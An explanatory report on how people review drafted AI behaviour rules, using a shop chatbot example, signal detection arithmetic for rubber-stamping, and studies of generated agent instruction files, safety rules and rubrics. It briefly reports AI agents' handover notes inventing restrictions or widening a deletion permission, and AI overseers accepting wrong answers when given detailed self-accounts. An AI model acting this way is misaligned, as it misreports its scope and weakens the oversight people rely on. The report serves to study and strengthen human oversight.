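# How people review, rank and correct the rules that AI models draft for AI behaviour

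## What a drafted rule is and where people come in

Companies and researchers steer AI systems with written rules, such as principles for a chatbot, criteria for grading answers, instruction files for coding agents, and policies on which tools an agent may use. Language models now draft many of these rules, and a person looks over the draft before it takes effect. A *drafted rule* is a statement of how an AI system should behave, written by a language model for a person to review. *Review* includes inspecting the draft, ranking it against others, editing it, and accepting or rejecting it.

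Take an online shop that sells kitchen appliances and answers its customers through a chatbot. Customers may return anything within 30 days of purchase, and they have 90 days if the item arrived damaged. A customer writes on day 41. The kettle was a birthday present, it came out of the box with a cracked base, and the chatbot has just refused a refund because the 30 days are over. The customer complains, a support manager marks the reply as wrong, and a language model turns the complaint into a rule for the manager to approve:

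> If a customer reports a damaged item, offer a full refund, whatever the date of purchase.

With this rule, the customer would have got the right answer. But someone who wanted a refund for a toaster they dropped two years ago would get the same answer, and for them it would be wrong. Nothing in the complaint would lead the manager to think of that second case, which is much of the reason drafted rules are hard to review. The manager sees one case and a one-sentence rule, and has to judge the rule's *scope*, the set of cases to which it actually applies.

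### Where drafted rules come from

The kettle rule came from feedback on a single answer, and commercial products already work this way. *Coaching tools*, a help page from the support-chatbot maker Ada, describes the steps. A manager picks a reply in an old transcript and types an instruction of up to 500 characters. The model then drafts the rule's scope by suggesting which kind of customer request the instruction should apply to, and the manager can refine that suggestion before saving. From then on, the chatbot takes the instruction into account in similar conversations.

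The way a developer asks for a rule probably influences what the model drafts. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) extracts rules from users' follow-up messages in chat logs, and its prompt calls for affirmative instructions, about what to do rather than what to avoid. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a project on labelling text, uses a prompt that requires a strict IF/THEN rule and an explicit statement of when the rule does not apply. The second format at least forces the model to write something about exceptions, so it might bring out some that the model would otherwise omit.

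Sometimes nobody has explained what was wrong with any answer, and the company has only a pile of choices: shown two replies, the staff preferred this one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the step from choices to rules as a compression problem. They look for a short list of principles, a "constitution", from which a language model can reconstruct the original choices:

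$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}(p_o,\ p(c)) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $c$ is the list, $p_o$ is the choices people made, $p(c)$ is the choices a model makes when it follows the list, and $n$ is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs in which the model and the people pick the same text. First, a model looks at each pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The algorithm then groups near-identical proposals, keeps one from each group at random, and has a model apply each remaining principle to the pairs. It drops principles that do not help reproduce the choices and, by default, those that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and the top $n$ form the constitution.

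Compressing judgements into a constitution loses information. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 65 human judgements and tested them on 65 others. When they deliberately reversed the judgements, the constitution considerably improved GPT-4o's agreement with them. On the real judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less often with the constitution than without it, perhaps because the model already matched the annotators better than a short summary of them could. The procedure also picks up people's bad habits. If the shop's staff tended to pick the longer reply, "prefer the longer reply" will score well, and a reviewer has to decide whether that is a rule or a bias. In the conference version of the paper, Findeis et al. (2025) demonstrate spotting such biases as one use of the procedure.

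The third source is existing documents. *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes a service that translates a company's policy document into formal logic. The guide suggests first having a language model rewrite difficult prose as numbered if-then rules, and tells the user to check the rewrite against the original. A sentence with a 30-day limit and a condition about packaging translates well, but "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" does not, because it states no condition or outcome.

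The last source is records of past work. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, has a model go through a client's help articles and the support tickets solved in the last 30 days. The model drafts up to three procedures per brand each week, and none takes effect until a person publishes it. Since May 2026, new customers have received their first three drafts within 24 hours of buying the add-on (Zendesk, 2026). Records like these show what experienced people did but mostly leave out why. The extraction prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) partly allows for this by having the model list unresolved or ambiguous details as well as the steps a human agent followed on a call. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, ran into the problem at a logistics company. They recorded two expert auditors working on disputed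 damage cases, and a model distilled 62 rules from 476 usable records. They needed several rounds of error analysis to find out that "C:" at the start of an auditor's comment amounted to an approval, a convention that all the experts used but no document mentioned.

### What an approved rule is used for

The simplest way to use a drafted rule is to put it in a prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, reads its instruction files at the start of every session. A rule in the prompt still applies after a chat ends, unlike a complaint typed into the chat. Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) started from this difference in developing *ConstitutionMaker*, a tool that turns feedback into principles.

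A rule can also serve as a criterion for a model that grades answers. A list of such criteria, often with weights, is called a *rubric*. For the shop, one criterion might be that the reply offers a refund when an item arrived damaged and the customer wrote within 90 days. Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a medical benchmark for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria to cover 5,000 conversations. In one less laborious arrangement from the survey, a model drafts the rubric, experts refine it once, and model graders apply it from then on.

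Developers can also train the rule into the model, using a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a model answers prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites each answer several times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers fine-tune a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, that model produces two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. The researchers train a preference model on these picks and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. About ten principles replaced all human labels for harm, but the researchers kept human labels for helpfulness. They chose the principles themselves, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, so these were not drafted rules. But a drafted rule can be used in the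 same way, and each sentence in it then affects a great many training comparisons.

The fourth use is an executable check. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service in which a developer states a rule in plain English and the software turns it into code in Cedar, a language for permissions. The service then checks every tool call an agent attempts through its gateway against that code before allowing the call. The shop could block the refund tool for any order older than 90 days, however a customer worded the request.

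The form a rule is written in can affect the decisions it produces. When Zha and colleagues gave a model their refined rules as a prompt, it decided 69.8% of 993 cases correctly, compared with 79.6% when the rules ran as Python code. The gap may not be due to form alone, because the code had also had 22 days of further engineering. On a separate set of 139 cases, the code scored 74.1%, while a model without the rules scored 82.7%. Still, a manager's approval of a rule's wording does not cover how the system will apply it.

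### What inspecting, ranking and editing can repair

To *inspect* a rule is to read it, perhaps next to its source or some sample replies, and approve or reject it. To *rank* rules is to put them in order, either to choose among drafts or to decide which rule takes priority. To *edit* is to change a rule's wording, or to add or delete a rule. Which of these helps depends on what is wrong with the rules.

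| Fault | In the shop | Inspecting | Ranking | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | "Items that arrived damaged qualify for store credit only" | Stops it, if the reviewer knows the policy | Helps only if a correct draft is on the list | Puts in the right remedy |
| Too broad or too narrow | A rule that takes in the dropped toaster, or one about cracked kettles alone | Stops it, and loses the sound part too | Favours a better-fitting draft, if there is one | Adds or removes a condition |
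| Missing rule | Nothing on presents, where the customer has no order number | Offers no text to object to | No help | Adds the rule, once somebody notices the gap |
| Conflict | The new rule beside an old one, "Never refund after 30 days" | Finds it if both rules are in view | Settles which rule wins | Turns one rule into an exception to the other |
| Different reading | "Arrived damaged": the manager means the kettle, the model counts a crushed box | Misses it in the wording; sample replies may show it | Helps if the reviewer ranks replies instead of wordings | Defines the term |

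Ranking drafts is the weakest of the three methods for most purposes, because the top-ranked draft can still be wrong. If all five drafts allow a refund for the dropped toaster, the top-ranked one does too. Editing can in principle fix any fault, but only once the reviewer has noticed it.

Models can write plainly wrong rules even when they are only supposed to summarise. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) counted restrictions that no source supported in the notes AI agents write when they hand over a task. They appeared in 13 of 1,044 notes by one small model and 26 of 1,094 by another. The true rates may well be higher, because the AI models that checked the notes read only those an automatic filter had flagged. Some mistakes concerned scope, such as turning permission to delete one record into permission to delete others.

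Software can help find conflicts and gaps. The AWS guide describes one report that flags contradictory rules and another that links every rule to statements in the source document, so a statement with no linked rule points to something the model left out. This works only if the missing rule is in the document. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested AI developers on building a support agent from a business's messy records. In some tasks, only a simulated client knew certain requirements, but the AI developers asked the client almost nothing. Similarly, the shop's manager may be the only person who knows about the trouble with presents, and a list of drafts does not prompt the manager to mention it. Anthropic in effect accepts that some gaps will surface later. For coding agents, it advises reviewing the generated instruction file once and adding a line whenever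 the model gets the same thing wrong twice.

Testing a draft rule on example cases catches many errors that reading it misses. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, had a model write a formal rule from the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt." A checker ran each draft against six cases hidden from the model and returned error messages so the model could try again. All five runs ended with a rule that passed, which a person could then adopt or refuse. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can pass every case and still be wrong in situations the cases don't cover. The shop's rule, for example, also passes if the test cases include kettles and blenders but every item arrived broken.

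The hardest fault to see is a rule that the model reads differently from the person who approved it, because the wording looks right to that person. Findeis and colleagues note that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model room to interpret it. AWS treats ambiguity as routine maintenance. Its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that rewrites the descriptions of terms to make ambiguous translations less frequent. At the logistics company, the distilled rules judged cases by the liability code on the screen, but the system displays the current code, not the original, and the code might have changed a moment earlier, during the review itself. A closer reading of the rules would hardly have revealed this. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in one round of revision before the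 team found the cause.

### Why approving a rule matters more than approving an answer

*Rubber-stamping* means approving items regardless of whether they are sound. A manager who approves nearly every drafted rule may be rubber-stamping, or the drafts may be good. Telling which requires giving the manager some rules already known to be faulty and seeing whether they are approved.

A reviewer who carelessly approves a single answer gives one customer a refund they should not have had, but an approved rule applies to every later case. Suppose the shop gets 300 reports of damaged items a month, and customers broke 20 of those items themselves. Under the drafted rule, the shop pays 20 wrong refunds a month until somebody notices. AWS advertises this broad application as a benefit, since a team can set a boundary once and have it apply across all its agents and tools. It is a benefit when the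 rule is right, and reading one rule carefully is much less work than reading 300 separate replies.

But the shop may take a long time to notice that the rule is too generous. The kettle rule exists because a customer complained, and customers who receive a refund for a toaster they dropped do not complain. If the rule had been too narrow, further complaints would have given the manager another chance to fix it. Without them, the review before approval may be the only point at which anyone looks for the error.

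## What an approval can tell us: a simple model of review

Over a few months, the model that drafted the kettle rule drafts 40 rules for the appliance shop, and the support manager approves nearly all of them. The shop's records show how many rules the manager approved, but approving nine drafts in ten doesn't mean the manager isn't reading them, as a little arithmetic shows.

### Two managers with the same approval rate

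Say that 6 of the 40 rules are faulty, so the share of faulty drafts, $p$, is 15%. The *hit rate*, $h$, is the share of faulty rules that the reviewer rejects or repairs. The *false alarm rate*, $f$, is the share of sound rules that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Suppose the manager rejects 30% of the faulty rules and 5% of the sound ones. With $N$ rules in all:

$$\text{faults left} = N p\,(1-h) = 40 \times 0.15 \times 0.70 = 4.2$$

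$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - [\,p h + (1-p) f\,] = 1 - (0.045 + 0.0425) = 91.25\%$$

The fractions are averages over many batches like this one, and a repaired draft counts as a rejected one.

A second manager might read nothing and approve a random 91.25% of the drafts. This manager rejects 8.75% of both the faulty and the sound rules, so about 5.5 faults get through. That is 1.3 more than the first manager missed, at the same approval rate, so we can't identify rubber-stamping from the approval rate alone.

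The approval rate would be a little more informative if the shop knew how many drafts were faulty. The first manager rejects 3.5 rules per batch, so even if every rejection removed a faulty rule, 2.5 of the 6 faulty rules would remain. But the shop doesn't know there are 6. If all 40 drafts had been sound, the same approval rate would mean the manager threw out 3.5 good rules and let no faults through.

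### Sensitivity and response bias

The first manager misses 70% of the faults. This manager may be barely able to tell faulty rules from sound ones, or may doubt many rules but reject one only when nearly certain. *Signal detection theory*, which took its modern form in statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s, separates these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI, on the grounds that oversight works only if the overseer reliably detects errors.

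In this theory, each rule arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Faulty rules arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since a sound rule can be oddly worded and the kettle rule reads perfectly well. The reader rejects a rule when the suspicion passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. *Response bias*, written $c$, describes where the reader has put the threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

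$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(16\%)$ is about −1. For the first manager, $d'$ is −0.52 + 1.64, or 1.12. For the manager who approves at random, the two rates are the same, so $d'$ is 0. The first manager's $c$ is about 1.08, and a positive $c$ here means the manager leans towards approval.

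| Manager | $d'$ | Faulty rules rejected (of 6) | Sound rules rejected (of 34) | Faults left | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, rejects only when fairly sure | 1.12 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 91.25% |
| Approves at random | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 91.25% |
| Reads equally well, rejects more readily | 1.12 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 65% |

The manager in the last row catches more faults than the one in the first, but only because this manager also rejects many more sound rules. The manager in the last row is no better at telling good rules from bad.

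A sensitivity of about 1.1 is plausible for an expert. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a $d'$ of 1.13. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, so the hit rate depends on the kind of fault as well as on the reader.

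The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies aimed at sensitivity would fail. Similarly, a course on spotting bad rules would do little to help a manager who already suspects that a rule is bad but approves it anyway.

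Approving most drafts can also be the right policy. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. In the terms used here, the reviewer should reject a rule once its level of suspicion is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a faulty rule as from a sound one, where

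$$\beta^* = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a sound rule}}{\text{cost of approving a faulty one}}$$

If both mistakes cost the shop the same, a manager with a $d'$ of 1.12 should approve about 96% of the drafts, more than the first manager did. If approving a faulty rule costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, the same manager should approve only about 46%. The second case is probably closer to the shop's, since a bad rule keeps causing bad refunds until somebody notices, but the shop has to supply the actual costs.

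People don't necessarily choose their threshold deliberately, though. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say yes, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no more stable. A drafted rule is also a kind of recommendation, so its mere presence might make a manager readier to accept it, although finding themes in sets of words is quite different from reviewing refund policies.

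### Testing with rules already known to be faulty

A test for rubber-stamping needs some rules known to be faulty and some known to be sound, planted among the ordinary drafts. If the manager rejects both kinds at the same rate, the approvals don't depend on quality.

Wixted shows why one kind isn't enough with a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is perfect, but a person with complete amnesia could get it too. A test made up only of faulty rules has the opposite flaw, because a manager who rejects everything gets full marks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar problem in AI models that check other models' work. Five of these overseers together rejected at least 99% of planted errors in every condition. But as the checked model's account of its own work grew more detailed,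 the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct answers to 96%. For similar reasons, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking reviewers' rejection rates but warns that a high correction rate doesn't establish good oversight.

A good way to make the test rules is to change one thing in a rule known to be right. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure like this for checking judgements in science, which involves establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference, and then introducing a single known error. The shop could start from "Offer a full refund on items that arrived damaged if the customer writes within 90 days of purchase" and delete the time limit. It would then show the two versions to different managers, or to the same manager some weeks apart. If they reject the version without the limit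 more often, the rule's topic or style can't be the reason.

The test has to be fairly large. With only six planted faults, the manager who approves at random would still reject at least one in 42% of tests. With 50 faulty and 50 sound rules, the shop could see a difference between the managers, because the first would reject about 15 faulty rules and 2.5 sound ones, while the random one would reject about 4.4 of each.

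It also helps to plant equal numbers of faulty and sound drafts. The formula for $d'$ breaks down when a rate is exactly zero, and the usual correction that Wixted describes is to count half an item instead of none. If a manager approves all 40 drafts, 6 of them faulty, the corrected rejection rates are 0.5/6 and 0.5/34, which give a $d'$ of about 0.8. With equal numbers, $d'$ would be zero, which is correct for a manager who rejected nothing.

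Even a well-made test with planted faults probably overstates how well the reviewer detects real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, cites evidence that planted defects can have this effect. They may be cruder than the faults a model produces by itself, and the shop can plant only the kinds of fault it has thought of.

The same paper gives a rule for deciding when to drop review altogether. If the share of faulty drafts is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent drafts are all sound is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/q$. So a team willing to tolerate 1% faulty rules would need roughly 300 carefully checked drafts with no faults before dropping review. Forty clean drafts would show only that the share is probably below 7%.

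### Faults that aren't visible in the list

So far the model assumes that a faulty rule looks at least slightly worse than a sound one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit condition for detecting a problem. Overseers must have the relevant cues available, notice them and interpret them correctly. When they review drafted rules, those cues are often unavailable.

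A rule's wording does not list the cases it covers. A manager who doesn't think of the dropped toaster has no more reason to suspect the kettle rule than a sound one, so $d'$ for this kind of fault is zero however slowly the manager reads. Supplying cases is one way to provide the missing cue. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and ran them on twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their written specifications 5 to 13 times as often, and the scenarios exposed ambiguities and contradictions in the specifications. Disagreement between models could therefore help a reviewer choose which cases to look at, although models can also agree on a bad answer.

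Approving or rejecting drafted rules cannot fix a missing one, such as the rule about presents. If the drafts leave out five rules that the shop needs, even a reviewer with a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms would leave all five gaps, and no figure in the model would change. People also seem to be poor at noticing gaps. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with some causes left out and a branch for "all other problems". People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. Splitting one cause into two branches also made it seem more important. If a model writes six rules about damaged items and none about presents, a manager might likewise feel that returns are well covered.

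Conflicts between rules are at least on the page, but the reviewer has to look at two rules together to see one. Among $n$ rules there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each rule can pair with $n-1$ others and this counts every pair twice. Ten rules make 45 pairs, 40 make 780, and 100 make 4,950. At one minute per pair, the shop's manager would need 13 hours to compare the 40 rules. If one pair in 200 conflicts, there are about 4 conflicts among 40 rules and 25 among 100. Approving a 41st rule looks like one more decision but creates 40 new pairs. Some conflicts also need three rules to appear, and 40 rules make 9,880 groups of three.

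### Attention, independence and an agreed truth

The arithmetic above assumes that each manager has one fixed hit rate, that the 40 rules are separate chances to catch a fault, and that everyone agrees which rules are faulty. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the last is the most problematic.

Attention varies with what reviewers expect and with what the machine shows them. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, a prompt told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained errors when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 such reviews, compared with none of 40 when the prompt gave the true figure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps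 from 90% to zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them answered before seeing the AI's answer, and those first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the fall. Only 12.5% of participants said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

Better drafts could make this problem harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which analyses how to govern AI output where errors have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. The manager's hit rate may therefore fall as the drafting model improves and faults become rarer. Even if the hit rate holds, 6.3 faults get through instead of 4.2 if the shop's model drafts three times as many rules with half the share of faults. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the skills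 needed for oversight also decay with long use of AI. Their position paper draws on studies of several kinds of work, and how quickly this would happen to someone reviewing rules is an open question.

The faults may not be independent, because the same model drafted all 40 rules and may have made one mistake six times, for example by taking "arrived damaged" to include a crushed box around an intact kettle. If the six faults are unrelated, the first manager has a 12% chance of missing all of them ($0.7^6$). If they all come from one misunderstanding, which the manager either sees or doesn't, that chance is 70%. An average of 4.2 faults remain either way, but in the second case the shop usually ends up with all six. However, a manager who does see the misunderstanding can fix all six rules at once, which is a reason to group similar drafts together.

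The shop can check the 90-day limit against its returns policy, but it has no agreed truth for "Greet customers by their first name." One manager finds that friendly, another finds it presumptuous, and neither is making an error that a test could count. If the shop scores one manager against the other's preferences, differences in taste will count as misses and false alarms. Langer and colleagues meet the same problem with unfair decisions and conclude that one first has to choose a standard of fairness. The shop can choose a standard too, for instance by letting the owner decide, but the hit rate then measures how well the manager predicts the owner's decisions.

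The shop can still check for rubber-stamping without an answer key by showing the manager two contradictory rules a few weeks apart, such as "Greet customers by their first name" and "Never use a customer's first name". A manager who approves both is probably not expressing a preference about names. The test isn't conclusive, because people's standards can change as they grade actual outputs, and the manager may have read a few hundred chats in between.

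## Benchmarks of drafted rules that nobody has reviewed

The calculation for the shop assumed that 15% of the drafts were faulty. Several research teams have tested rules exactly as a model drafted them, which gives a rough idea of how much a reviewer would have to fix. Most of these tests score a whole file or list by its results. A poor score can come from one bad rule or from twenty useless ones, so these tests don't measure the share of rules that are faulty.

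### Instruction files for coding agents

Many coding agents have a command that makes the model look over a software project and write an instruction file for it, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The team gave four agents programming tasks from real projects and counted a task as solved if the agent's code passed all the tests. The agents worked with no instruction file, with one generated by their own command, or with one written by the project's developers. The tasks included 300 from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark built from 11 popular Python projects, none of which had an instruction file. The team collected another 138 from 12 lesser-known Python projects that did have one, and could compare all three conditions only on those tasks.

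| Agent and model | Popular projects, no file | Popular projects, generated file | Lesser-known projects, no file | Lesser-known projects, generated file | Lesser-known projects, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
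| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

On average, the generated files lowered the success rate slightly and the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, but chance could easily explain either change. The gap of about 4 points between the two kinds of file is harder to explain by chance (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

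Those 4 points don't measure the value of review. The developers probably included things the drafting model couldn't have known, and nobody tested how well they could have done by correcting the generated file.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. The generated files seem to have fallen short because they mostly repeated the project's own documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted that documentation, the generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generated included an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner. Current models may draft better files than these older ones, although using a stronger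 drafting model didn't reliably help in the study.

This adds a fault to the ones in the shop's table: a rule can be true but redundant, and cost money every time the agent follows it. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task on the lesser-known projects fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. A reviewer who checks only whether each line is correct would leave those instructions in. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend doing without generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to what the documentation doesn't already cover.

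### Where later studies disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 58 tasks, chosen because the agent had solved each one once or twice in three trial runs. It solved 50.0% without rules, and 63.8% with either a hand-picked set of good rules or rule files drawn at random from GitHub. Rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having any instructions at all makes the agent work more carefully. If so, correcting what the rules say would hardly affect the success rate.

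The evidence for any benefit is weak, though. In a second experiment, the same agent without rules solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks, more than it solved with at least three of the seven rule sets in the first experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that all seven beat the 50.0% baseline, which would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent. But all seven are compared with the same run without rules, so if that run was unlucky, every rule set would look good.

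Zhang and colleagues also removed rules one at a time from a set of 18. Removing any of three rules lowered performance by more than 5 points, and all three were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". Removing any of four others raised it by more than 5 points, and those were all instructions to do something, such as "follow code style". Removing any of the remaining 11 made little difference. The pattern is no longer statistically significant with a cut-off of 10 points instead of 5. It is still worth testing on drafted rules, which they did not set out to study, because some drafting prompts ask for instructions to do something, including the prompt described earlier for extracting rules from user logs.

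Studies also disagree about whether instruction files make agents faster and reduce the text they process. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which agents finished sooner and processed less text when they had an AGENTS.md file, the opposite of what Gloaguen and colleagues found. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) objects that such a study did not control for how the instructions reached the agent. So far there is no firm evidence that a typical instruction file changes whether an agent solves a task, and its effect on time and text processed remains unsettled.

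### Safety rules tested without correction

Drafted safety rules did better, at least on the available measures. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that checks after each step whether an agent has caused harm. Each rule names the tool whose use triggers the check, describes the harm in plain language and lists steps for repairing it. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs code. The system checks whether a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder and, if so, has the agent delete the copy.

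Xiao and colleagues wrote a set of such rules by hand and had GPT-5 draft another. They gave the model a description of the agent and its tools, three hand-written rules as examples, and some risky tasks from the same collections as the test tasks. Nobody corrected the drafts. The researchers then gave risky tasks to three types of agent and counted how many of the resulting incidents the rules detected.

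| Type of agent | Incidents with drafted rules | Detected by drafted rules | Detected by hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 557 | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| Handles household objects in a simulation | 149 | 96.0% | 100% |
| Uses a web browser | 44 | 88.6% | 93.6% |

For the code agent, the drafted rules missed about 86 incidents and the hand-written rules missed 25, with nearly the same number of incidents in each test. For the household agent, the researchers had written 31 rules and the model only 20, which may account for some of the difference. The browser figures are based on five misses by the drafted rules and three by the hand-written ones.

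Xiao and colleagues report that some drafted rules were too specific and others too abstract. A rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave could miss other dangerous objects, while a rule that a microwave "may cause a fire hazard" did not identify any particular act and so was more likely to flag harmless ones. Some drafts also prescribed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The researchers conclude that people need to check and correct drafted rules.

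The detection figures can show that a rule is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. A rule that treated every use of the microwave as an incident would detect all the microwave fires. Xiao and colleagues counted wrongly flagged safe tasks only for the hand-written rules, which flagged none of 85.

The system also drafts a new rule after each incident to block similar plans. When the process started from drafted rules, these follow-up rules prevented a repeat in about 90% of cases for all three types of agent. The kettle rule would pass such a test too, even though it also covers the dropped toaster, because it prevents a repeat of the original complaint.

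### Drafted rubrics and experts' rubrics

For rubrics, researchers can compare a draft with what an expert wrote for the same question. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, did this with the medical benchmark for which physicians wrote tens of thousands of criteria. A fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, drafted a rubric for each question. The researchers then looked for the closest drafted match to each of the physicians' criteria and counted a criterion as missed if even that match was too dissimilar:

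$$\text{missed} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{j}\, s(c_i, \hat{c}_j) < \tau\right]$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_m$ are the physicians' criteria, $\hat{c}_j$ are the drafted ones, $s$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the cut-off. The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.2, the drafts missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the drafted criteria matched none of the physicians'. Both figures fell to about 41% when the model was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions, though the drafts then contained more repetition.

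These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. At 0.1, only 9% of the drafted criteria lacked a counterpart. A criterion without a counterpart may also be a good one that the physician left out.

Dhole and Agichtein print an example with a much clearer fault. The question comes from someone in labour at a small rural health post, and the draft lists ten scored criteria. Five of them take points away for good behaviour. For instance, a reply loses five points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The grader adds up the points for every criterion a reply meets, so a reply that does everything right earns 17 points, loses 17 and ends up with zero. A reply that meets the other five criteria but makes all five mistakes gets full marks. Faults like this may help explain why human-written answers to the benchmark's questions averaged −0.035 under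 the drafted rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians'. Removing the five minus signs would fix the rubric, but a reviewer who read only the wording of the criteria, and not their points, would miss the fault.

The same study shows why similarity of wording is a weak measure of quality. After the model was trained on physicians' rubrics, a standard measure of overlap in wording between its rubrics and theirs rose from 0.19 to 0.25, but similarity in meaning, as another model judged it, fell from 0.52 to 0.48. The trained model's rubrics also matched the physicians' slightly less well on which answers scored highly than did rubrics from an untrained model that had only seen some random examples. The training seems to have taught the model to imitate how physicians write. Overlap can mislead even for a single rule. If the shop deletes the 90-day limit from its rule on damaged items, the rule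 becomes faulty, but every remaining word still appears in the sound version.

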